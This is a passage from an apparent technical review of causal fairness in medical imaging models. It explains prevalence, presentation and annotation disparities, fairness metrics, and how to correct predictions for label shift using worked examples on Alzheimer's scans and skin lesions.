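A model that uses age should give younger patients with the finding a risk of 17% and older ones a risk of 63%. A model made to ignore age gives both groups 46%, which is too high for the younger patients and too low for the older ones. If the clinic orders further tests whenever the risk is above 50%, the model that ignores age selects none of the 305 patients with the finding. The model that uses age selects the 190 older ones, 120 of whom have the disease.

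The age-blind figure also depends on the mix of patients. At a clinic where 80% of patients are older, the correct risk for someone of unknown age with the finding is 57%. The age-specific risks are still 17% and 63%. They don't change because the only arrow from the selection variable $S$ points at age, and using age as an input blocks the path from $S$ to the disease.

### The no-bias criterion

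Jones and colleagues divide the input into condition features ($X_Z$), which the condition causes, and group features ($X_A$), which group membership causes. On a brain scan, $X_Z$ consists of the signs of Alzheimer's and $X_A$ of the signs of ordinary ageing. In a photograph of a skin lesion, with race as the sensitive attribute, $X_Z$ is the lesion and $X_A$ includes the colour of the surrounding skin. Group features can also be non-biological. If the attribute is where patients live, and hospitals in different places use different scanners, the marks that each scanner leaves on an image are group features.

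A dataset meets the no-bias criterion if the group features say nothing further about the label once the condition features are known:

$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

Both probabilities are conditional on $I = 1$ because they are for people in the dataset. The simplest diagram that meets the criterion has two separate parts, $A \rightarrow X_A$ and $X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$. The group features do not improve the predictions of an ideal model trained on such data. A badly trained model may still do worse for some groups. Jones and colleagues call this algorithmic bias, to distinguish it from bias in the dataset.

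Connecting $A$ to any of the three variables in the other part opens a path between $X_A$ and $Y$. This gives three kinds of disparity:

- **Prevalence disparity**, $A \rightarrow Z$. The condition is more common in one group, so $P(Z \mid a)$ varies with $a$. The path is $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$. Knowing $X_Z$ does not block it, because $X_Z$ is an effect of $Z$ and lies off the path.
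- **Presentation disparity**, $A \rightarrow X_Z$. The same condition looks different in different groups, so $P(X_Z \mid Z, a)$ varies. Here $X_Z$ is a collider on the path $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, and conditioning on it opens the path.
- **Annotation disparity**, $A \rightarrow Y$. People with the same condition get different labels, so $P(Y \mid Z, a)$ varies. Nothing blocks the path $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Y$.

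*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all three with chest X-rays of men and women. A higher proportion of the men than of the women in the dataset may be ill, doctors may diagnose one sex at a later stage of the disease, or the two sexes may be labelled under different policies. Selection into the dataset can also create a disparity without a direct arrow from $A$, as it did with the link between age and smoking in the cancer registry.

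An open path allows the criterion to be violated, but the violation may be small. If the brain scan finding were 400 times as likely in patients with Alzheimer's as in patients without it, the risks would be 95% for the younger patients and 99% for the older ones, so age would add very little. If the scan settled the diagnosis, age would add nothing, even though the disease would still be six times as common in the older group.

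The name of the criterion is a little misleading, because a dataset can violate it without anyone having been treated unfairly, as the brain scans do. Jones and colleagues therefore have to judge separately, for each pathway, whether the model should use the information that comes through it.

### Where the idea of an unfair pathway came from

Outside medicine, Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, defined discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome along causal pathways that should not exist. They give the example of a construction firm that hires workers partly on a test of physical strength. Sex affects the results, but the job requires strength, so the path from sex through the test to the hiring decision seems acceptable. The same path would be discriminatory at an accounting firm, and a path through an applicant's number of children would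 be unacceptable at either firm.

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) writes the size of the unfair effect, for a set of unfair paths $\rho$, as

$$\Delta^{\rho} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1,0;\rho) - Y(0)\,]$$

$Y(1,0;\rho)$ is the outcome a person would have if the attribute were 1 along the unfair paths and 0 along all the others. $Y(0)$ is the outcome they would have if it were 0 along every path.

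Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, applied the idea to decisions about individuals. Under an earlier definition, counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Chiappa and Gillam object that this treats every effect of group membership as unfair. Their counterexample is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair pathways only.

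People can disagree about whether a pathway is fair. In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) return to college admissions and argue that the pathway through choice of department may be fair with respect to the college's responsibility but unfair with respect to society's, if discouragement kept women from applying to other departments. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women prefer, the pathway would be unfair on any view. These three cases could produce identical admissions data.

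Nabi and Shpitser also proposed making predictions for an imagined population. They look for a "fair world", a distribution $p^*$ that is as close as possible to the actual distribution $p$ (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) while keeping the unfair effect within chosen limits. They then compute predictions from $p^*$.

New applicants pose a difficulty because they come from $p$. Suppose a biased test lowers women's scores by 10 points, and a woman scores 70. Her score in the fair world is uncertain, so Nabi and Shpitser average over the scores that someone like her might have had there, and their prediction doesn't use her own score. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct her score to 80, which keeps the information about how well she did compared with other women. The accuracy of this correction depends on the causal model that supplied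 the 10 points.

Nabi and Shpitser tried their method on records of defendants in a Florida county, predicting who would reoffend. For illustration, they treated the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path from race as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, and leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%. But the test records came from the actual world, so these figures measure accuracy under $p$, and a different model could be the most accurate under $p^*$.

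### Turning fairness into a change of population

Jones and colleagues combine the judgement about which pathways are fair with transportability. In their framework, the target population P* has the fair pathways but none of the unfair ones, and a fair model is one that performs well in P*.

In a selection diagram, only unfair pathways get an arrow from $S$. The arrow points to the condition $Z$ if the prevalence disparity is unfair, to $X_Z$ if the presentation disparity is unfair, and to the label $Y$ if the annotation disparity is unfair. The next three sections cover these cases.

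If every pathway is fair, there is no $S$ in the diagram at all. P* is then the same as P, and so

$$P^*(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X)$$

ERM approaches the right-hand side, which gives the correct risks of 17% and 63% for the brain scans. A held-out IID test set is also a fair test here, because the target population has the same distribution.

When a model trained by ERM cannot read a patient's age well enough from the scan, Jones and colleagues suggest supplying it as an extra input. They compare this to how doctors consider a patient's risk factors as well as the image. Training the model to hide age would instead take that information away, and a later proof shows that removing useful group information cannot improve predictions on IID data.

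### Breast cancer in men and women, and osteoporosis by age

The same argument covers fair presentation disparities. Breast tissue differs in density between men and women, so the same cancer can look different on a scan. Suppose that 10% of the people scanned have cancer, in both sexes. In men, a suspicious mass shows up in 90% of those with cancer and 5% of the others. In women, whose tissue is denser, the figures are 60% and 15%. A mass then means a 67% risk for a man and a 31% risk for a woman, and a sex-blind model trained on equal numbers of each would give 45% to both. (These numbers are invented too.)

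The difference in density will still be there when doctors use the model, and nobody would call it unjust. It is therefore appropriate for a model trained by ERM to learn that a mass means different things in the two sexes. However, few men get breast cancer, so a real dataset may contain too few male cases for the model to learn the male pattern, and the model's average error would hardly show this failure.

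The example of a fair annotation disparity is osteoporosis, a loss of bone strength that doctors can diagnose from CT scans. Other diseases can produce similar features, and how common each is depends on age. A doctor who sees the same features in a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old may reasonably diagnose them differently. A model trained by ERM will probably learn to do the same from bone density and other signs of age in the image.

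In this example, the model learns how doctors diagnose, whereas in the other two it learns a fact about bodies. Doctors elsewhere may diagnose differently, so Jones and colleagues consider ERM appropriate on the condition that the hospitals using the model apply the same diagnostic criteria as those that supplied the data.

### The real deployment population and the imagined just one

Deciding which pathways are fair takes medical and ethical knowledge. As a rule of thumb, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the pathway would still exist there. If it wouldn't, the pathway is probably unfair. Their example is a historical labelling policy that left some groups under-diagnosed, which counts as unfair if nobody expects it to continue in deployment.

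But an injustice may well continue after a model is put into use. Suppose clinicians at the hospital test one group of patients less often than another, and the hospital uses the model on next year's patients without changing how it orders tests. The pathway from group to label is still there. If "deployment" means next year's actual records, the pathway is fair under the rule and ERM is the right method. ERM would predict next year's diagnoses well, but the same model would be wrong for an imagined population where everyone gets the test.

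A legitimate difference may also disappear at deployment. Suppose the osteoporosis model is used at a hospital that diagnoses everyone from the same bone measurement, regardless of age. The pathway from age to the label is gone, so it counts as unfair under the rule, even though the first hospital treated no patient unjustly. ERM then fails in the real deployment population, but it is still right for an imagined population in which only the injustices have been removed.

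Jones and colleagues anticipate some of this. They call the rule a "simplistic guide" and describe the target as potentially hypothetical, so an injustice doesn't become fair just because it persists. Jones and Glocker say the judgement is one for an expert in the field. They also ask for the best possible performance in the target population, whereas the 2023 paper asked for perfect performance. The newer wording suits the brain scans better, since no model could make perfect predictions for patients whose risk is 63%.

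This reply deals with the under-diagnosed patients, but the rule then adds little, because anyone who can imagine the unbiased setting must already have decided which differences are biases. The rule is still useful as a prompt, because researchers who apply it have to state what they expect to change.

The imagined population is not always the better target, either. Suppose asthma affects 20% of children in a polluted neighbourhood and 10% elsewhere, and a symptom is four times as likely in a child with asthma as in a child without it. A child with the symptom then has a 50% chance of having asthma in the polluted neighbourhood and a 31% chance elsewhere. If the pollution is an injustice, a just population wouldn't have it, and a model designed for that population would give every child with the symptom a 31% chance. It would underestimate the risk for the children who breathe the polluted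 air now. For diagnosis, it makes more sense to remove distortions in how the data record disease and to keep real differences in disease, however they arose. A model used to distribute money for prevention might need a different target.

Removing a pathway also leaves open what should replace it. If someone judged the effect of age on Alzheimer's to be unfair, both age groups would have the same rate in P*, but that rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, so the risk given the finding could be anywhere from 17% to 63%. Among earlier methods, Nabi and Shpitser's takes the fair distribution closest to the actual one, while Chiappa and Gillam's gives everyone the value of a baseline group along the unfair pathways. Jones and colleagues do not prescribe a choice, so researchers using their framework must specify the new mechanism in P* as well as remove the old one.

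### Three views of group fairness

Many fairness researchers do not consider a target population. In their paper on fair representations, Jones and colleagues sort the literature into three views, without taking a position on which is ethically right.

**Group parity** requires some property of the model's predictions, such as the share of people it classes as positive, to be equal across groups. **Best IID performance** requires the model to be as accurate as possible for each group on data like the training data. **Generalising to an unbiased population** is the view described above. The table applies all three to the brain scans and to the hospital that tests 80% of one group and a third of another, for patients with the same record and a true risk of 30%.

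| View | Brain scans with the finding, younger / older | Unequal testing, more tested / less tested |
|---|---|---|
| Group parity | Any scores that equalise the groups overall | Any equal scores, including 10% / 10% |
| Best IID performance | 17% / 63% | 24% / 10% |
| Unbiased population | 17% / 63% | 30% / 30% |

The last two views agree when all the pathways are fair, because the unbiased population is then the same as the training population. If any pathway is unfair, the two views differ, and a model that performs better on the usual test set can be a worse model.

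Parity can conflict with both. A perfect model would diagnose Alzheimer's in 50 of the 1,000 younger patients and 300 of the 1,000 older ones. To diagnose it in 175 patients in each group instead, the model would have to misdiagnose at least 125 healthy younger patients and miss at least 125 older patients with the disease. Researchers call it levelling down when a method achieves equality by making a model worse for some or all groups. This may be tolerable when sharing out places or jobs, but it is hard to defend in a diagnosis.

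### Metrics that preserve bias and metrics that transform it

The choice of view affects the choice of fairness metric. In 2021 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, divided metrics into bias-preserving and bias-transforming ones, according to how they handle bias that already exists in the data. A useful test is to imagine a model that reproduces every label in the dataset:

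- It always satisfies a **bias-preserving** metric such as equal opportunity, which requires the model to find the same share of positive cases in each group. The labels determine who counts as a positive case.
- It can fail a **bias-transforming** metric such as demographic parity, which requires the model to class the same share of each group as positive. It fails whenever the labels themselves are unequally distributed.

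Jones and colleagues recommend bias-preserving metrics when all the pathways are fair and bias-transforming metrics when some are not. Chiappa and Isaac similarly conclude that demographic parity is suitable if every path from the attribute to the label is unfair, and that equal error rates or calibration are suitable if every path is fair. (Calibration here means that predicted risks match outcomes within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out to be positive.) If even one path is unfair, a model that reproduces the labels perfectly satisfies both equal error rates and calibration while keeping all of the unfair influence.

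Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics more broadly, because they read European Union law as aiming at substantive equality. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* compares this kind of equality to a race in which everybody starts from the same point. The recommendation makes sense in loans or hiring, where past disadvantage may account for much of the difference between groups. But applying demographic parity, which is one of these metrics, to Alzheimer's and age would produce the 250 or more wrong diagnoses in the last example.

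Jones and colleagues treat both kinds of metric as necessary but not sufficient signs of an unbiased model. Choosing patients at random, for example, would satisfy demographic parity. The metrics are also too crude for a dataset with both fair and unfair pathways, such as one in which old people have more disease and one ethnic group gets fewer tests.

In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, people argued about metrics without discussing the pathways. In the Florida data, the tool classed 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. ProPublica took this as evidence of bias. The company behind the tool replied that defendants in the same risk category reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Both sides had their numbers right, but because 52%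 of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended according to the records, an imperfect tool could not have satisfied both criteria.

Chiappa and Isaac consider the conflict irrelevant, because both criteria treat the records as accurate about who reoffended. Police patrol some neighbourhoods much more heavily than others, so people there are more likely to have an offence recorded. If that pathway from neighbourhood to record is unfair, both criteria are the wrong kind of metric.

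Even in the fair case, a metric can change when the model has not. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when disease rates change within groups, some fairness criteria for a fixed classifier stay the same while others change. In the brain-scan example, if the disease rate among younger patients rose from 5% to 10%, the finding would still appear in 40% of those with the disease. But the share of younger patients with the finding who are ill would rise from 17% to 31%, so comparing that share across age groups would give a different result.

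### Why the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even an optimal model trained on representative data should be expected to perform differently across groups. An optimal model here is one that gives the true probability of the label for each input, which is what ERM approaches. Researchers who compare a medical model's performance across groups often treat such a gap as a sign of unfairness.

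In the brain-scan example, the optimal model that uses age has an expected squared error of 0.046 for younger patients and 0.184, four times as much, for older ones. No other model could do better for the older group with the same information. Their outcomes are harder to predict because many of them have an intermediate risk, while most younger patients are clearly at low risk.

A worse model can even have more equal error rates than the optimal one. Suppose the clinic orders further tests for patients whose predicted risk is at least 40%. The age-blind model predicts a 46% risk for everyone with the finding, so it selects 40% of the ill and 10% of the healthy in both age groups, and its error rates are equal. The optimal model selects all the older patients with the finding but none of the younger ones, whose risk is only 17%. It therefore selects 40% of the ill older patients and none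 of the ill younger ones. The optimal model fails equal opportunity, one of the metrics recommended for fair pathways, while the age-blind model satisfies it.

Pfohl and colleagues derive this pattern from the causal diagram. If groups differ only in how common the condition is, and inputs with the same label have the same distribution in every group, any model that does not use group membership has equal error rates across groups. An optimal model that does use it is calibrated in every group, but its error rates generally differ. Calibration within each group is therefore a better check for the fair case than equal error rates. Optimality does not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of the diagrams they studied.

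They propose a controlled comparison that asks whether a known difference between the groups accounts for the gap. It computes

$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[\,m(R,Y) \mid A=a\,] - M_a$$

Here $m$ is the performance metric, $R$ the model's risk score, and $M_a$ the average of the metric over the whole population, weighted so that a control variable has the same distribution as in group $a$. If the control variable explains the gap, $T_a$ is zero. Which variable to use depends on the diagram:

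| How the groups differ | Model without group membership | Optimal model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Only in their inputs, with the same risk for each input | The inputs | The inputs or the risk score |
| Only in how common the condition is | The label | The risk score |
| In how the condition presents | None of the three in general | The risk score |

Simulations agreed with these predictions. Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on US census data, where they did not know the true diagram. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether the person had public health insurance. Using race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs did not generally explain the performance gaps between groups. For income, the improvements were smaller, and differences in the other inputs explained more of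 the gaps.

A result of zero does not show that the model is good. If groups differ only in their inputs, even a very poor model that ignores group membership will pass when the inputs are the control variable. Controlling for the risk score has a similar weakness, because a badly fitted model can be calibrated in every group. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using the controlled comparison alongside the ordinary one, and choosing the control variable based on what researchers know about how the data arose.

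Their analysis of the optimal model also assumes that the labels are correct and that the data represent the population in which the model will be used. For age and Alzheimer's, this requires doctors to be equally good at detecting the disease in younger and older patients.

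## Skin lesions and unequal access to care: when a group's disease rate is distorted

In the brain-scan example, disease rates really did differ between groups. Jones and colleagues pair it with an example in which the difference comes from who gets to see a doctor. A model learns to predict biopsy results from images of skin lesions. People enter the dataset only if they can get to a dermatology clinic, and access depends on race, so the rate of skin cancer in the records can be wrong for one group. *Etiologies of Melanoma Development and Prevention Measures* gives evidence of unequal access, citing a study in which 49% of white people but only 5% of people from minorities had ever had a full skin examination by a physician.

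Suppose 1,000 members of an under-served group have a lesion that needs checking. Of these, 600 live near a clinic, and 60 of them have skin cancer. The other 400 work outdoors in the countryside, and 140 of them have skin cancer, a higher rate because they get more sun. Only the people near the clinic can get an appointment. A finding appears in 40% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

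| | In the records | Everyone with a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Have skin cancer | 60 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Have cancer and the finding | 24 | 80 |
| Have the finding but not cancer | 54 | 80 |
| Risk of cancer, given the finding | 31% | 50% |

ERM learns a disease risk of 31%. The correct figure is 50% in the target population, where everyone with a lesion sees a dermatologist. The model would work well as long as the clinic saw only people who live nearby, but it would underestimate the risk once a mobile clinic reached people farther away.

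### Two diagrams for the same distortion

The simpler diagram has a direct arrow $A \rightarrow Z$ from race to disease, and the selection variable $S$ also points at $Z$. The arrow from $A$ represents the fact that the disease rate varies with race in the records, although race has not made anyone in the example healthier. The arrow from $S$ represents the fact that the rate will be different in the target population.

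The other diagram shows how the distortion arises. Race and place of work both affect whether a person enters the dataset, and place of work also affects the risk of cancer:

$$A \rightarrow I \leftarrow \text{place of work} \rightarrow Z$$

As in the cancer registry, conditioning on the collider $I$ can link race to disease even if the two are unrelated in the population.

Unequal access does not always distort the disease rate. If the clinic turned away half of the group at random, the records would contain about 500 people and 100 cancers, which is still 20%. The rate changes only if ill and healthy members of the group have different chances of entering the dataset. By Bayes' rule,

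$$\frac{P(Z=1 \mid a, I=1)}{P(Z=0 \mid a, I=1)} = \frac{P(Z=1 \mid a)}{P(Z=0 \mid a)} \times \frac{P(I=1 \mid Z=1, a)}{P(I=1 \mid Z=0, a)}$$

In the example, 30% of the people with cancer and 67.5% of the others enter the records. The last ratio is therefore 4/9, so the true odds of 1/4 become recorded odds of 1/9. The recorded rate may instead be too high if people with poor access see a doctor only when a lesion worries them.

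The second diagram also suggests a remedy that the first does not show. If at least some outdoor workers reached the clinic, the model could use place of work as an input, which would block the path. ERM would then learn that the same finding carries a risk of 31% for people near the clinic and 68% for outdoor workers, and both figures would be right in the target population. The 50% in the table is an average of the two.

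### Correcting the odds

Without that extra input, the model needs a correction. Both diagrams leave the appearance of the disease alone: given $Z$, the condition features $X_Z$ do not depend on race or on entry to the dataset. So $P(X_Z \mid Z)$ is the same in P and P*, and only the base rate differs. Write $\pi_a$ for the recorded rate in group $a$ and $\pi^*_a$ for the rate in the target population. In the training population,

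$$\frac{P(Z=1 \mid x, a)}{P(Z=0 \mid x, a)} = \frac{P(x_Z \mid Z=1)}{P(x_Z \mid Z=0)} \times \frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}$$

The target population has the same equation with $\pi^*_a$ in place of $\pi_a$. Dividing one by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{odds}^*(x, a) = \text{odds}(x, a) \times \frac{\pi^*_a/(1-\pi^*_a)}{\pi_a/(1-\pi_a)}$$

For the under-served group, the factor is (1/4) ÷ (1/9) = 9/4. The model's 31% corresponds to odds of 4/9. Multiplying by 9/4 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%.

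The factor is the same for every patient in the group, but its effect on the predicted risk depends on how informative the image is:

| Likelihood ratio of the image | Risk learned by ERM | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 100 | 92% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The correction never changes how patients rank within a group, so measures of ranking within the group can't reveal the problem. But the problem does affect decisions based on a fixed risk threshold. With a threshold of 40%, a clinic using the uncorrected model would send nobody in this group with the finding for further tests.

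Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image classification tasks. They compared balanced development data with test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the difference in disease rates. Recalibrating with the new rates kept it close to zero, even when the rates were slightly wrong, and reduced the expected loss from wrong decisions by 25% on average. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant, was not enough. Division can't make the correction needed for the under-served group, which adds the same amount, $\log(9/4) \approx 0.81$, to everybody's log-odds.

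Few researchers make such a correction. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. However, their experiments tested the correction under favourable conditions. They created each shift by sampling images according to their labels, which guaranteed that the diseases looked the same before and after the shift. They also changed disease rates across a whole dataset, whereas unequal access changes the rate for one group.

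### What the correction requires

A target rate that is too low or too high leaves some of the error in place or creates a new one. If the hospital assumed 15% for the under-served group, the corrected risk would be 41%, and if it assumed 25%, the risk would be 57%. The hospital can't simply use another group's rate. *Educational Intervention and Melanoma Prognosis in Black People* gives annual melanoma rates in the United States of 2.3 per 100,000 for Black people and 18.4 for white people. Some of that gap may come from missed diagnoses, but melanoma really is more common in people with fair skin, so the pathway from race to disease is partly fair and partly unfair. The target rates should keep the fair part. They must also describe the people who would bring a lesion to the clinic if everyone had access, which population figures per 100,000 don't do directly.

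**Group membership.** Suppose a second group also has 1,000 people with lesions and a true rate of 20%, but all of them reach the clinic. ERM gives its members with the finding the correct risk of 50%, and applying the factor of 9/4 to them would raise it to 69%. If the records don't include race, the hospital has to estimate it. Jones and Glocker trained a classifier to distinguish lighter from darker skin types in dermatology images, and it reached an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (Skin type is only a rough guide to race.) For a patient whose group is uncertain, the right prediction is an average of the corrected risks, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group in the target population:

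$$P^*(Z=1 \mid x) = \sum_a P^*(Z=1 \mid x, a)\, P^*(a \mid x)$$

Jones and colleagues also mention hiding group membership from the model as a possible remedy for unfair prevalence disparities. In this example, a model that could not distinguish the groups would learn a risk of 44% for everyone with the finding. That estimate is better for the under-served group and worse for the other, and the pooled disease rate would still need correcting.

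A biopsy result reflects the disease, which also causes the lesion's appearance, so the label does not depend on the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* suggests checking this by asking whether digitally editing the image could have changed the label. Editing couldn't change a biopsy result, but it could change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" based on looking at the lesion. When a model predicts such verdicts, the image causes the label, so multiplying the odds by a ratio of disease rates is not justified.

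The derivation assumes that the model has learned the true probabilities in the training population. Neural networks often haven't, so the hospital should first calibrate the model on held-out records.

If the records contained no cancers from the under-served group, ERM could learn a risk of zero for everyone in that group, and multiplying by a correction factor would leave it at zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes the same limit for a classifier that rules out the correct label before the correction. If cancers look the same in both groups, the hospital could still learn the likelihood ratios from the other group's patients and combine them with the target rate.

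### Reweighting and resampling

The hospital can also make the correction during training. It weights each record by the target frequency of its label in that group divided by the recorded frequency. For the under-served group, the weights are 20/10 = 2 for people with cancer and 80/90 = 8/9 for the others. The 24 people with cancer and the finding then count as 48. The 54 with the finding but not cancer also count as 48, so the model learns a 50% probability of cancer for people in this group with the finding. The ratio of the two weights is 9/4, the same factor as before.

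Resampling does this by changing how often each record appears. The hospital would make 600 draws, with 120 from the 60 people with cancer, so that each appears twice on average, and 480 from the 540 without. The repeated records add no new information about what cancer looks like, so a model can overfit to those 60 patients.

Many researchers instead resample to make the classes equally common. This in effect assumes a disease rate of 50%, so the model would give everyone with the finding a risk of 80%. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that balancing classes can itself create a shift in prevalence. Balancing may help a network learn a rare class, but the network's predictions still need to be corrected to the target rate afterwards.

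Weights that depend only on the inputs would not help either. In *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) weight the patients in a study so that their average characteristics match published averages for the target population. This corrects covariate shift, but here the same image carries a different risk of cancer in the two populations. All 78 people with the finding would get the same weight, so the cancer rate among them would still be 31%.

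In theory, correcting the model afterwards and weighting the records lead to the same predictions, provided the model is flexible enough. In practice, correcting the model is usually easier because it does not require retraining. The effect of weights can also fade as a deep network trains. Weights are still useful for testing, because applying them to the validation records may give a better estimate of a model's error in the target population (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*).

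### Estimating the target rate from unlabelled images

A hospital that does not know the target rate can estimate it without more biopsies. It needs images of lesions from the target population, which it might collect by sending nurses to photograph lesions throughout the under-served community. New images from the same clinic would only reproduce the recorded rate of 10%.

The estimator in Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, uses a classifier's error rates. Suppose a classifier flags every lesion that has the finding. On labelled records it flags 40% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions. If it flags 16% of the new images, then

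$$0.16 = 0.4\,\pi^* + 0.1\,(1-\pi^*)$$

and so $\pi^* = 0.06/0.3 = 20\%$. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but it must flag the two kinds of lesion at different rates, and the estimate becomes less precise as those rates get closer. With 1,000 new images, this classifier would give a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even if its error rates were known exactly.

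An older method uses the predicted probabilities. It starts from the recorded rate, corrects every prediction to that rate, and takes the average of the corrected predictions as the next estimate. In the example, the model predicts a risk of 31% for the 16% of people with the finding and 6.9% for the rest, so the first average is 10.7%. Correcting the predictions to 10.7% gives an average of 11.4%, and repeating these steps gradually brings the estimate to 20%.

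Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this procedure can't get stuck at a false optimum. In their experiments on handwritten digits, everyday objects and images of diabetic eye disease, the procedure outperformed methods based on error rates, as long as the model was first calibrated with a separate adjustment for each class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate. On medical images, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the journal version of the study by Godau and colleagues, reports accurate and reliable estimates across the 30 tasks.

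### Would more data remove the disparity?

Jones and colleagues write that an unfair prevalence disparity "may disappear in the limit of infinite data or with targeted data collection". That depends on the images and on where the new data come from.

More records from the same clinic would not help. With 600,000 people instead of 600, 24,000 would have cancer and the finding, 54,000 would have the finding but no cancer, and the risk among people with the finding would still be 31%. Dockès and colleagues warn that collecting more data from the same sources does not correct systematic bias.

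The remark is right if the image is enough to determine the diagnosis. If no cancer ever looks like a harmless lesion, every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, and the base rate has no effect on the correct prediction, provided it is neither 0% nor 100%. With enough examples of every kind of lesion, ERM would learn a rule that works in both populations. The 2023 paper already assumes something like this when it requires perfect performance. The bias remains for real lesions whose images leave some doubt about the diagnosis.

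Targeted collection also works because it changes the training population. If the hospital examined the 400 outdoor workers as well, the records would contain all 200 cancers among 1,000 people, and ERM would learn 50% without correction. Examining another 400 people who live near the clinic would leave the estimate at 31%.

### When the appearance or severity of a lesion affects who comes

The correction can do harm if people enter the dataset because of what their lesions look like. *Causality matters in medical imaging* notes that patients get a biopsy only if a visual examination raises suspicion, so biopsy records do not represent all pigmented lesions. But if selection depends only on the image, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in the biopsy records as it is across all pigmented lesions.

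For example, suppose that all 160 people with the finding reach the clinic, along with a random quarter of the 840 without it. The records then hold 370 people, 110 of whom have cancer. The cancer rate is 30% in the records and 20% in the full population, but half of the people with the finding have cancer in both. ERM's answer of 50% is therefore correct, and adjusting it to the true base rate would wrongly lower it to 37%. As with the trial in Los Angeles, the right formula depends on what caused the difference in rates.

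Severity is a bigger problem because an image may show only part of it. People with poor access to care often reach a doctor late. *Disparities in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnosis and Survival Among American Indian and Alaskan Native Patients* describes US registry data in which 23.9% of American Indian and Alaska Native melanoma patients had cancer that had already spread at diagnosis, compared with 12.1% of other patients. Tumours thicker than 4 mm were also more common (11.2% against 4.6%). In *Association Between Area Deprivation Index and Melanoma Stage at Presentation*, a study of 941 patients at an Alabama hospital system, patients from the least deprived quarter of areas accounted for 36% of early diagnoses but only 12% of late ones.

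These figures come from people who already have a diagnosis, so they don't measure how many cancers the clinics missed. But they suggest that the recorded cancers in an under-served group can look different from the ones missing from the records. In the diagram, severity affects both $X_Z$ and $I$. Conditioning on $I$ then opens a path from race to the appearance of the disease, and $P(X_Z \mid Z)$ differs between the records and the target population.

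To see the effect, suppose that half of the 200 cancers are early and half are advanced, and that the finding appears in 20% of early cancers and 60% of advanced ones. The overall figure is still 40%. Suppose also that the 60 cancers in the records are all advanced, and that nothing else has changed:

| | Risk learned by ERM | After the 9/4 correction | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the finding | 40% | 60% | 50% |
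| Without the finding | 4.7% | 10% | 14% |

The correction is now too large for people with the finding and too small for people without it, whose cancers are often early. Estimating the cancer rate from unlabelled images would also go wrong, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. In the clinic's records, the finding appears in 60% of cancers, so if 16% of the new images show it, the equation gives a cancer rate of 12% instead of 20%.

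If the biopsy reports record how advanced each cancer was, the hospital can treat harmless lesions, early cancers and advanced cancers as three separate labels. The correction then multiplies the predicted probability of each label by the ratio of its target rate to its recorded rate and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The assumption of unchanged appearance holds again if lesions at the same stage look alike in both populations. The correction also requires some early cancers in the records, but the last example had none from the under-served group.

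## Ultrasound referral at different stages: when the same disease looks different by group

Unequal access to dermatologists changed how common skin cancer was in the records. Referral timing changes how a disease looks, because patients get scans at different stages. Jones and colleagues give the example of diagnostic ultrasound in places with different referral policies, where patients in one place get scans earlier in their disease than patients in another. The scanners also differ, so a model can use traces in the image to identify where a patient comes from.

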